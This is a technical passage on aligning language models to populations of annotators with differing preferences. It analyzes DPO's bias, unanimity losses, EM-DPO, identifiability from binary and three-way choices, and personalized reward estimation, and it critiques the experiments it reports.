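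The loss can also need extra labels when the types agree. For the two types with leads of 1 and 5, it keeps 73% of the pairs, but $y_2$ wins 99.8% of those. Results that are nearly always the same give little information about the size of the lead, so the loss needs 3.6 times as many labels as separate estimates.

Discarding pairs also changes which comparisons the policy learns from. In the summaries example, a short–medium pair is five times as likely to be kept as a short–long pair. If the policy class contains the optimal policy, this affects only how quickly each lead converges. A more restricted class can't fit every pair exactly, so training will favor the pairs on which types tend to agree.

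### Why the loss cannot use disagreement

A developer would naturally want to learn something from a vote of nine to one. Shirali and colleagues prove that no consistent direct loss can. Their theorem assumes that

- there are more than three types, all equally common, and each labels every pair once;
- people follow the Bradley-Terry model;
- the training loss is an average of losses on individual pairs;
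- the loss on a pair depends on the prompt and the responses only through the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give those responses.

If such a loss is consistent whatever the types' rewards are, its value on a pair with any disagreement does not depend on the policy, so those pairs have no influence on training.

We can see why with just two user types. In each population below, the average lead is zero, so a consistent loss must have its minimum at $h=0$.

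| Population | Both choose $y_2$ | Both choose $y_1$ | A chooses $y_2$, B chooses $y_1$ | A chooses $y_1$, B chooses $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both types indifferent | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| A favors $y_2$ by 3, B favors $y_1$ by 3 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 90.7% | 0.2% |
| A favors $y_1$ by 3, B favors $y_2$ by 3 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 90.7% |

At the minimum, the derivatives of the outcomes' losses with respect to $h$, weighted by how often the outcomes occur, must sum to zero. Let $p$ and $q$ be the derivatives for the two split votes. The last two rows differ only in which split vote is common, so both sums can be zero only if $p=q$. In the first row, the two unanimous outcomes must then together contribute $-2p$. But in the second row the unanimous outcomes are much rarer than the split votes, so they can't offset the split votes' contribution unless $p$ is zero.

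A split vote could mean that both types are indifferent and happened to choose differently, or that they have strong and opposite preferences. The loss has no information about which population produced the vote. The correct lead is the same in both cases, but votes split at very different rates, so any weight on split votes would bias the result in at least one of the populations.

The published proof covers every value of the average lead and has three steps. The first shows that the loss can depend on the policy only through $h$, and not on the total probability that the policy gives the two responses. Changing the rewards of *other* responses changes this total under the optimal policy, but it doesn't affect the labels on the pair or the correct ratio between its two probabilities. The ratio that minimizes the loss must therefore be the same whatever the total is.

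The second step writes down the condition for a minimum. Let $g_o(h)$ be the push from a pattern of labels $o$, which records what each type chose. For every combination of choice probabilities whose log-odds average $m$,

$$\sum_o P(o)\,g_o(m)=0.$$

The third step uses extreme populations in which only a few patterns occur. Suppose there are four types, A to D, where A, B and D are almost certain of their choices, at least one of them favors each response, and their leads sum to zero. C's lead must then be $4m$. Only two patterns have non-negligible probability, and they differ only in C's label. For the two pushes to balance, the push when C chooses $y_1$ must be $-e^{4m}$ times the push when C chooses $y_2$. The same rule holds for D.

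Now suppose that A is nearly certain to choose $y_2$, B is nearly certain to choose $y_1$, and both C and D are uncertain. Four patterns remain, all with disagreement. The rule from the previous paragraph expresses all four pushes in terms of a single one, $g$, and the condition for a minimum becomes

$$g\,(2z_C-1)(2z_D-1)=0,$$

where $z_C$ and $z_D$ are the probabilities that C and D choose $y_2$. For any average lead there are populations in which neither probability is one half, so $g$ must be zero. The argument needs one type fixed on each side and two free ones, hence the requirement of more than three types.

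Shirali and colleagues concluded in their February 2025 preprint, and again in the abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 conference paper, that no sample-efficient consistent direct loss exists even with full feedback from every type. That is a fair description when there are many types. With two or three, the single-pair calculations above suggest that the loss can be nearly as efficient as separate estimates, at least when the average lead is small.

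### From two types upward

The theorem also holds for two and three types, and a shorter argument proves it for any number. (The results from here to the end of the discussion of unequal shares are new derivations and do not come from the paper.)

Let $z_u$ be the probability that type $u$ chooses $y_2$, and let $w_u=(1-z_u)/z_u=e^{-\Delta_u}$. The probability of a pattern is then $\prod_u z_u$ times the product of $w_u$ over the types that chose $y_1$. The first factor is common to all patterns and drops out. With two types, the condition for a minimum becomes

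$$g_{\varnothing}+g_A\,w_A+g_B\,w_B+g_{AB}\,w_Aw_B=0,$$

where the subscripts show who chose $y_1$. Fixing the average lead at $m$ fixes the product $w_Aw_B$ at $e^{-2m}$, so $w_B=e^{-2m}/w_A$. The condition is now a constant plus a multiple of $w_A$ plus a multiple of $1/w_A$, and it must hold for every value of $w_A$. That is possible only if both multiples are zero, so $g_A=g_B=0$. The two unanimous patterns survive because their terms are both constant, and they only have to cancel each other.

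With more types, the condition is a sum of products of different $w$'s on the surface where the product of all the $w$'s is fixed. Two such products are proportional on this surface only if their exponents differ by the same amount for every type. With one label per type, each exponent is 0 or 1, so only the empty product and the product of all the $w$'s are proportional. The other products are linearly independent, so their pushes must be zero.

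This version also shows that a loss cannot use disagreement even when nobody feels very strongly. The published proof relies on types that are almost certain of their choices, but this one does not need them, because these products are linearly independent on any small region of the surface. If everyone's lead were limited to 1 point, or even to 0.1, a loss still could not use any split vote.

### Two labels from each type

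The restriction to one label per type matters much more. If each type labels the pair twice, the exponents run from 0 to 2, and more products become proportional. For two types, these outcomes have relative probabilities that depend only on the average lead:

| Number of times A and B choose $y_2$ | Relative probabilities |
|---|---|
| (2, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 0) | $1 : 4e^{-2m} : e^{-4m}$ |
| (2, 1) and (1, 0) | $1 : e^{-2m}$ |
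| (1, 2) and (0, 1) | $1 : e^{-2m}$ |
| (2, 0) | no counterpart |
| (0, 2) | no counterpart |

In the second row, the outcome with one dissenting vote by type B is paired with the outcome with one dissenting vote by type A and two by type B. Both outcomes involve disagreement, but given that one of them occurred, it was the first with probability $\sigma(2m)$. A developer can therefore use both in a consistent direct loss by maximizing the probability of the observed counts given the difference between A's count and B's. Statisticians call this probability a conditional likelihood. It doesn't depend on how far apart the types are, which the developer doesn't care about.

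The rule for any number of types and labels is simple. The labels on a pair are unusable only if one type chose $y_2$ every time and another chose $y_1$ every time. With one label per type, any disagreement is of this kind. With more labels it quickly becomes rare, at least for types that are indifferent:

| Number of types | Usable with 1 label per type | With 2 | With 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 88% | 99.8% |
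| 3 | 25% | 72% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 44% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 11% | 93% |

For short against medium, a second label from each type raises the usable share from 9.4% to 28%. These shares are not directly comparable, because the developer pays for six labels instead of three. But for the same precision, a loss that uses the six labels together needs about a quarter fewer labels than one that treats them as two separate rounds and keeps only the unanimous rounds.

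The two labels can come from different people of the same type, because all members of a type have the same reward. This avoids the problem of annotators remembering their first answer, but the developer has to know everyone's type, which the methods based on repeated labels do not require.

### When types are not equally common

If type A makes up two thirds of the population and type B one third, the average lead is $(2\Delta_A+\Delta_B)/3$. Unanimous votes with one label from each type have log-odds of $\Delta_A+\Delta_B$, which weights the types equally instead of two to one. Giving A's label more weight in the loss can't correct this, because on the surface where the weighted average is constant, no two of the products are proportional any more, not even the empty and full ones. So no direct loss of this kind can be consistent here with only one label per type.

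The developer can solve this problem by collecting labels from each type in proportion to its share of users. The odds that two members of type A and one member of type B all choose $y_2$ rather than all choosing $y_1$ are $e^{2\Delta_A+\Delta_B}=e^{3m}$. In general, if the developer collects $N$ labels per pair in these proportions, the unanimity loss is consistent when its margin is multiplied by $N$. It is as if the larger type were several equally common types with the same reward.

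In the example of the offended minority, this means nine labels from type A and one from type B. The ten annotators agree once in about 6,400 rounds, so a single unanimous vote takes about 64,000 labels. When they agree, they choose the inoffensive response 99.8% of the time. The loss correctly reverses DPO's ranking, but it needs more labels than any developer would collect for one pair.

This case also shows how much the result relies on the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, type B should choose the offensive response about once in 36,000 comparisons, and the estimate of how strongly type B feels depends on how rare that choice is. If 3% of all labels are random clicks, type B picks the offensive response 1.5% of the time, and the loss puts that response ahead by 0.02 instead of behind by 0.6. Estimating each type's lead separately has the same weakness, because it also means inferring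 strong preferences from how rare the opposite choice is.

### An experiment with Llama-3-8B

Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimity loss on a language model using the HH-RLHF dataset. They kept the prompts and responses but replaced the human labels with simulated ones from three user types. One type preferred long texts, one short texts and one medium-length texts. Each type's reward depended only on the total length of prompt and response, so the average reward was known exactly. After dropping texts longer than 512 tokens, they had 160,800 training pairs and 17,104 test pairs.

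For the baseline, a user of random type labeled each pair once, and the researchers trained Llama-3-8B on these anonymous labels with DPO. They also trained it as a reward model in the usual way. They then trained both again with the unanimity loss and measured how often each model ranked a test pair in the same order as the average reward.

| | Anonymous labels | Unanimity loss | Gain in each of five runs (percentage points) |
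|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 67.4% | 71.7% | 1.0, 2.0, 6.4, 3.3, 8.7 |
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% | 2.9, 6.6, 6.1, 3.9, 1.9 |

The unanimity loss did better with every random seed, although the gains varied a lot for such a simple reward. Shirali and colleagues describe the average gain of 4.3 points as 368 additional test cases, but 4.3% of 17,104 is about 735, and 368 would fit a test set half that size.

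The comparison does not account for the cost of the labels. When the three types disagreed on a pair, the researchers redrew their labels until all three agreed, rather than discarding the pair. Every pair therefore got a label, and both methods trained on 160,800 pairs. But a consensus among three indifferent types takes four rounds on average, or 12 labels, while the baseline used one label per pair. With the rewards from the summaries example, a short–medium pair would take an average of 11 rounds and a short–long pair 57. A developer with a fixed budget would have to choose between many pairs with one label each and far fewer pairs with unanimous labels, and the experiment doesn't test that choice.

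Redrawing also made the labels less noisy. If the average lead is 1 point, a consensus of three types favors the better response 95% of the time, whereas a single person who shared the average reward would choose it 73% of the time. Some of the gain may therefore come from less noise rather than removing DPO's bias. Training DPO on the same total number of anonymous labels would help separate the two explanations. Redrawing also avoided the selection effect, because it kept pairs on which the types rarely agree. Real people can't relabel a pair dozens of times until they reach a consensus by chance, so a real dataset would lose most of those pairs.

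The largest difference in the results is between the two kinds of model. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the average reward 18 points more often than the policy trained with the consistent loss. So in this experiment, other sources of error mattered more than the inconsistency of the loss. A policy can express a preference about length only through the probabilities it gives to whole sequences of tokens, which may be harder to learn than a score. This is another reason for a developer to consider training a separate reward model for each type.

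### Weighting pairs by how much annotators agree

Other methods also favor pairs on which annotators agree, but for a different purpose. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) object that DPO usually treats a vote of three to two like a vote of five to nothing. Their method assumes that each pair has one true preference, which may be a tie, and that annotators report it with errors. It alternates between estimating the true preferences from the votes and estimating each annotator's accuracy from those preferences. It then drops the pairs estimated to be ties and trains with DPO on the rest, giving more weight to pairs with more agreement among reliable annotators.

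The method gives contested pairs only moderately less weight than unanimous ones. If all five annotators are equally reliable, a vote of three to two gets a weight of 0.51 and a unanimous vote gets 0.88, so the method keeps learning from contested pairs unless it classifies them as ties. It classifies many of them this way. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, the share of ties rises from 12% under a simple vote to 29% under this method.

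When Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref, the method raised DPO's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of win rates against a GPT-4 model, from 35.6% to 38.3%. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the score rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the Arena-Hard score fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Most of the benefit came from the re-estimated labels. When the weights were used without the reliability estimates, Llama's AlpacaEval score was almost the same as DPO's, at 35.8%, and its Arena-Hard score was lower, at 42.5%.

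These gains are useful if disagreement comes mainly from carelessness or lack of expertise, but the benchmarks don't measure whether the policy serves users with different rewards. Huang and colleagues say their latent preference is a way of combining votes and need not be an objectively correct answer. But when an annotator regularly disagrees with the rest, the model can only attribute this to unreliability.

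In the summaries example, type C mildly prefers medium summaries and usually joins the majority in choosing them over short and long ones. Types A and B each oppose the majority on the comparison they care about most. A method that starts from the majority's choices would probably rate type C as the most reliable and become more confident that medium is best. The unanimity loss puts medium last because it counts only agreements that include both type A and type B.

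## Learning the types or their rewards first

With one label per type, a consistent direct loss has to ignore every split vote. Developers can avoid this if they give up direct training and learn the types' rewards first. Shirali and colleagues outline how this works when the developer knows each annotator's type:

1. Fit a separate reward model to each type's labels.
2. Average the models' scores for each response, weighted by the types' shares of the population.
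3. Relabel a set of response pairs according to the average.
4. Run ordinary DPO on the new labels.

This is consistent because the labels in both training stages now follow the Bradley-Terry model. Users of the same type share a reward, so each reward model converges to that type's true reward, up to a constant that doesn't affect comparisons. The new labels all come from a single reward, the average, so DPO learns the right leads.

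When relabeling pairs, the developer should draw each label at random, using the Bradley-Terry probability for the difference in average reward. If the developer always marks the response with the higher average reward as the winner, DPO pushes that response's lead towards infinity. In the three-summaries example, the medium summary trails the short one by 0.33 on average, so it should win 41.7% of the relabeled pairs, compared with 50.3% of the original ones. The developer can avoid the noise of the random draw by weighting each of the two possible labels by its probability in the loss. The developer can also label pairs that no person has compared.

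With separate reward models, split votes are useful because each type's label changes only that type's model. The theorem about split votes doesn't apply because it covers losses whose only unknown is the policy, which represents only the average lead. The types don't have to label the same pairs. Showing that short is ahead of medium by two standard errors takes about 390 labels with separate estimates and about 600 with the unanimity loss.

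The saving is much larger for the offended minority, where a single unanimous vote takes about 64,000 labels. Suppose the developer has measured type A's lead of 0.5 accurately. If type B then gives 270 labels and none favors the offensive response, the developer can be 95% confident that type B opposes it by more than 4.5 points, which is enough to give the other response the higher average reward.

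The developer has to train and store a reward model for each type. Small types need less precise models, because an error in a type's reward affects the average only in proportion to the type's share. The developer also has to know who belongs to which type, which is harder.

### What one binary choice per user reveals

Chidambaram and colleagues ask when choices alone are enough to identify how tastes vary across a population. They assume that rewards are linear in known features, so that user $i$'s reward is $\theta_i\cdot\phi(x,y)$, and that the weights $\theta_i$ follow an unknown distribution.

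If each user makes only one binary choice, the distribution of users' weights is not identifiable, because two equal groups with opposite weights produce the same win rates as users who are all indifferent. From this they conclude that binary comparisons are not enough to learn diverse preferences, however large the dataset.

This conclusion is too strong for a single policy that maximizes average reward. The counterexample shows that binary choices don't reveal the distribution of tastes, but it doesn't show that they fail to reveal the average, because the average weight is zero in both populations.

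The 2009 working-paper version of the identification theorem by Fox and colleagues makes the distinction exact. Take two responses that differ by $d$ in a single feature. Expanding the win rate around $d=0$ gives

$$P(d)=\frac12+\frac{d}{4}\,\mathbb E[\theta]-\frac{d^3}{48}\,\mathbb E[\theta^3]+\dots$$

The logistic curve is symmetric around one half, so only odd powers of $d$ appear. We can therefore learn the average weight and the average cube from near-ties, but not the average square, which measures how strongly people feel in either direction. The working paper shows that the average square can be recovered if people's weights on two features are statistically independent, because then $\mathbb E[\theta_2^2]=\mathbb E[\theta_1\theta_2^2]/\mathbb E[\theta_1]$, and both terms on the right are odd moments. But independence is hard to defend when, for example, people who like long answers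 also tend to like formal ones.

*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), needs no features but assumes exactly two types. With at least five responses, anonymous binary comparisons then determine each type's rewards and share, except for a set of populations of measure zero. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a survey, calls this generic identifiability, whereas strict identifiability allows no exceptions. Two equally large groups with opposite tastes are one exception. Changing the shares to 51% and 49% usually removes it in theory, but every win rate then lies between 49% and 51%, so distinguishing the types would take very many labels.

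### Why a third response helps

Suppose three responses have values of −1, 0 and 1 on some feature, and half the users give that feature a weight of 3 while the other half give it −3. Each user chooses one response with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options.

| Response | Opposite tastes | Everyone indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 47.6% | 33.3% |
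| 0 | 4.7% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 47.6% | 33.3% |

Comparisons between any two of these responses would split evenly in both populations. With three options, people with strong tastes in either direction avoid the middle one, so the share who choose it indicates how strong tastes are, even though opposite tastes cancel out.

The general argument again uses small differences. Give two of the three responses the same features and let the third differ from them by $d$. Its share of the choices is

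$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{e^{d\theta}}{2+e^{d\theta}}\right]=\frac13+\frac{2d}{9}\,\mathbb E[\theta]+\frac{d^2}{27}\,\mathbb E[\theta^2]-\frac{d^3}{81}\,\mathbb E[\theta^3]+\dots$$

The average square now appears, and Fox and colleagues prove that no later term is missing either. The coefficient of each power of $d$ is zero only if $J$, the number of alternatives to the response in question, is a root of a certain polynomial. Its coefficients are whole numbers, and the first and last are 1 or −1, so its only possible whole-number roots are 1 and −1. Half the terms vanish in the binary case, $J=1$, but none vanish with two or more alternatives, so a developer with unlimited data can work out every moment of the weights.

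For the moments to determine the whole distribution, the theorem needs several conditions:

- **Known features and logit choices.** Rewards are linear in features that the developer can measure, and people choose among the options as in the example above.
- **Moments that don't grow too fast.** If $m_l$ is the average of $\|\theta\|^l$, the sum of $m_l^{-1/l}$ over all $l$ must be infinite. This is Carleman's condition, and it ensures that no other distribution has the same moments. Normal and exponential distributions satisfy it, as does any distribution with bounded weights. A log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of people who care enormously, does not.
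- **Continuous variation around a tie.** The features of the responses must be able to vary slightly in every direction from a point where all the responses are alike.
- **Tastes independent of the options.** Users with different tastes must see the same mix of prompts and responses. This can fail if people judge answers to questions they wrote themselves.

Requiring variation around a tie brings back the practical problems of near-ties. They are worse here because the average depends only on the slope at zero, while higher moments depend on ever finer details of the curve. Fox and colleagues warn that even when the distribution of types is identified, estimating it can be an ill-posed problem, in which tiny errors in the choice shares cause large errors in the estimate. Three-way choices are therefore more useful to a developer who wants to find the types than to one who only wants the average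 reward.

### Many choices from each user

In the third case that Chidambaram and colleagues consider, each user makes many binary choices. The log-odds of a user's choice between two responses equal $\theta_i$ times the difference in their features. If the comparisons vary in every feature, these equations have a unique solution for $\theta_i$, so the developer learns each user's reward separately.

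This requires at least as many different comparisons as there are features. It also requires knowing the probability of each choice, which a single answer doesn't reveal. A reward model built on a language model can have thousands of features, so few users would answer enough questions.

Finding a few types takes much less data, because the developer can combine evidence from users who answer alike. Two binary choices per person are enough to distinguish opposite tastes from indifference. If users have weights of 3 or −3 and two responses differ by 1, a user makes the same choice twice 91% of the time, compared with 50% for an indifferent user. The paper is subtitled *The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*, but ternary preferences are therefore necessary only when each user makes a single choice.

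### EM-DPO

Expectation-maximization (EM) is a standard way to fit a model when part of the data is missing. Here the missing part is each user's type. Chidambaram and colleagues propose EM-DPO, which estimates the types, trains a policy for each type and uses the policies to improve the estimates.

The developer first chooses the number of types $K$ and creates $K$ copies of the reference policy. Let $\hat w_k$ be the estimated share of type $k$, and let $P_k(c)$ be the probability of choice $c$ according to the induced reward of policy $k$. Each round has three steps:

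1. **Infer each user's type.** The probability that user $i$, who made choices $c_{i1},c_{i2},\dots$, belongs to type $k$ is

$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\hat w_k\prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_{l}\hat w_l\prod_j P_l(c_{ij})}.$$

2. **Update the shares.** The new $\hat w_k$ is the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over all users.
3. **Retrain the policies.** Policy $k$ trains with the DPO loss on everyone's choices, with user $i$'s choices weighted by $\gamma_{ik}$.

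Suppose there are two equally common types, and a user's three choices have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 under the first policy and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 under the second. The products are 0.336 and 0.1, so there is a 77% probability that the user belongs to the first type. The user's choices then get a weight of 0.77 in training the first policy and 0.23 in training the second. The same formulas work for choices among three responses if the three-way choice probability replaces the logistic function.

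EM's result can depend on its starting point. If all the copies start out identical, every user is equally likely to belong to each type, so all the policies get the same training and don't systematically diverge. The researchers therefore start from groups found by K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. EM can still settle on a solution that is only locally best, or stall at a saddle point. When the data don't identify the types, as with one binary choice per user and opposite tastes, very different sets of types fit equally well, and which set EM finds depends on the starting point. Shirali and colleagues object that EM adds considerable complexity and has no guarantees.

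If EM-DPO did find the right types, its output would be enough to target the average reward. Each policy's induced reward gives the leads in its type's reward, so substituting the average into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{\hat w_k}.$$

This is a weighted geometric mean of the types' policies. In the offended-minority example with $\beta=0.1$, it gives the offensive response 0.25% of the time, which is optimal. Picking one of the two policies at random in proportion to the types' shares would give that response 89% of the time. A language model can't easily sample whole responses from a geometric mean, but a developer could relabel pairs using the induced rewards and then run DPO.

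### Combining the policies to limit regret

Chidambaram and colleagues instead combine the policies by minimizing the largest regret of any type. A type's regret is how much reward it loses relative to a policy trained for that type alone. They can estimate this without a separate reward model by using the induced reward of policy $k$ as type $k$'s reward. The full algorithm is a game in which one player adjusts the policy to reduce the regrets and the other puts more weight on the types with the highest regret. This takes a lot of computation because it requires generating new responses throughout training and scoring them with all $K$ policies.

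In their experiments, the researchers use a version that needs less compute. It starts with equal weights $\lambda_k$ on the types and gives user $i$ a weight of $\sum_k\lambda_k\gamma_{ik}$. It trains one policy with weighted DPO for a few batches, measures the regrets, raises the weights of the types with the most regret and repeats. Another version leaves the $K$ policies as they are and finds the best probabilities for choosing among them at random. This is a small zero-sum game that standard algorithms solve quickly, but the developer has to keep every policy.

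The version that needs less computation doesn't fully solve the min-max problem. Each round still runs DPO on labels from several types, so it can only produce policies that DPO would learn from some reweighted population. Within that population, DPO ranks responses by Borda score.

### Experiments with hidden types

Chidambaram and colleagues tested their methods by training the language model Mistral 7B on simulated choices. One experiment used 990 phrases, each with a score of −1, 0 or 1 on one of five personality traits. They created three types of user with different weights on the traits. Types 1 and 2 had exactly opposite weights and each made up 30% of the population, while type 3 made up the other 40%. Each user chose only once, from two or three phrases.

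The table gives the share of test pairs that each method ranked correctly. For methods that produce several policies, the table uses the best policy for each type.

| Method | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with known types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, binary choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

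Three-way choices helped the two opposite types, whose preferences cancel out in binary data, but did not help type 3. This pattern fits the theory, whereas a general benefit from the extra information in a three-way choice would probably have helped type 3 too. But most of the gap to the results with known types remained, and ordinary DPO did best of the three methods on type 3. The traits also take only three values, so the experiment doesn't meet the theorem's condition of continuous variation.

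The other experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of survey answers from different countries. The researchers simulated 1,500 users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each of whom answered 32 questions. For each question, the researchers drew the preferred answer from the distribution of answers in the user's country and picked the rejected answer at random from the other options. Each choice was between only two answers, but the method could use all 32 of a user's choices to infer the user's type.

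EM-DPO was 2.9 percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO for Britain and 1.3 points more accurate for Pakistan, but 1.7 points less accurate for Indonesia and 0.7 for Mexico. It had larger reward margins than ordinary DPO in all four countries, meaning that its induced reward put the preferred answer further ahead. Its margins were even larger than those of DPO with known countries, which the researchers take as a sign that it may have found structure within countries. But larger margins aren't necessarily better, because the optimal policy's margins equal the true differences in reward.

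The aggregation step reduced the largest regret in both experiments:

| Method | GlobalOpinionQA | Personality data |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret, cheaper version | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Ordinary DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Equal mix of the types' policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

These regrets are for the types that EM-DPO inferred, and the rewards also come from the inferred policies, so the results depend on whether EM-DPO clustered the users correctly. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from reweighting. Equal type weights give every user the same weight, so the algorithm starts out as ordinary DPO. With the step size the researchers used, a type with a regret of 3 in all 20 rounds would end up with less than twice the weight of a type with no regret.

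Longer training could explain some of the difference. The aggregated policy trained on up to 160,000 examples, more than three passes through the 48,000 pairs in GlobalOpinionQA. Regret leaves out the KL penalty, so a policy can lower its regret by moving further from the reference policy. It can even earn more reward from a type than that type's own policy does, and the researchers count these negative regrets as zero. Three of the four inferred types in GlobalOpinionQA had zero regret, but the policy wasn't necessarily optimal for them.

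The number of types is also hard to choose. The researchers compared several values of $K$ on validation data from each group. Accuracy showed no trend, and they chose four types because reward margins peaked at four or rose only slightly with more. They also used four for the personality data, although it had three true types. Each additional type also requires training and storing another policy.

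### Estimating each user's reward from a few labels

A developer can also estimate a reward for each user without using types. To do this with few labels, recent methods assume that every user's reward is a weighted combination of the same small set of base rewards. They estimate the base rewards from everyone's data and only a few weights for each user.

In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) use two base rewards and a shared starting point for the weights. They train the starting point so that one gradient step on a new user's labels gives a good personal reward model, with extra emphasis on users whose choices are hard to predict. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also assumes linear rewards, but studies whether one model can infer a new person's reward from a few example choices in its input.

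So far, the gains from personal rewards are small. Cai and colleagues tested their method on 1,287 users from PRISM, with an average of six conversations each. A single Bradley-Terry model for everyone predicted 64.4% of choices correctly, and earlier personalized methods scored between 61.5% and 64.4%. The new method scored 65.3% with a newer underlying model and 64.9% with the one that most of the other methods used. On Reddit summaries, with 100 training labels from each of 20 users, the new method scored 69.6% and the single model 67.8%.

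These users may have similar tastes, or their labels may be too few to show how they differ. If the labels are too few, averaging the personal rewards may not remove DPO's error. Each user's weights would stay close to the shared starting point, which comes from fitting many users' choices, so the average could resemble the reward that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model learns from pooled data. Cai and colleagues measure how well their method predicts each user's choices but do not test the average.

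In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) works out when shared base rewards can be learned efficiently. The users' weights must vary enough to cover every direction in which a change in the base rewards would alter someone's best response. For example, if all users weigh detail and humor in the same proportion, their choices reveal how responses score on that combination but not on detail and humor separately. This wouldn't matter for those users, but it would for someone who cares only about humor. So the disagreement that causes errors in DPO is useful here, provided the developer knows which labels came from the same user.

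When the condition holds, a simple method that always acts on its current estimates keeps its total regret bounded however long it runs. When the condition fails, regret grows at least logarithmically for a broad class of methods. Kang assumes that a fixed set of users keep giving feedback, and that each user's best response beats all others by some minimum amount. The result therefore applies to serving returning users individually and doesn't guarantee accurate reward estimates from a handful of labels.

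Even without a shared starting point, averaging personal estimates can give the wrong answer. Aiyer and Shao analyze a method that estimates each user's lead by maximum likelihood, restricted to the range of possible leads, and then averages the estimates over users. This restriction biases the estimates. For example, if a user's true lead is at the maximum, the estimate can be too low but never too high. Adding users doesn't remove the bias, and it shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels per user.

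In the earlier comparison of medium against short, the average lead is −0.33. If leads can't exceed 3 points in either direction, one label per user makes every estimate either 3 or −3, so the average estimate depends only on the win rate and is +0.02. With ten labels per user, it is −0.12, which has the right sign but is only about a third of the true size. Aiyer and Shao prove that to rank responses whose average utilities differ by $\varepsilon$, the uncorrected method needs at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels per user, while $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is enough with a bias correction. In their simulations, the uncorrected method needed many more labels per user in harder populations, while the corrected methods were hardly affected.
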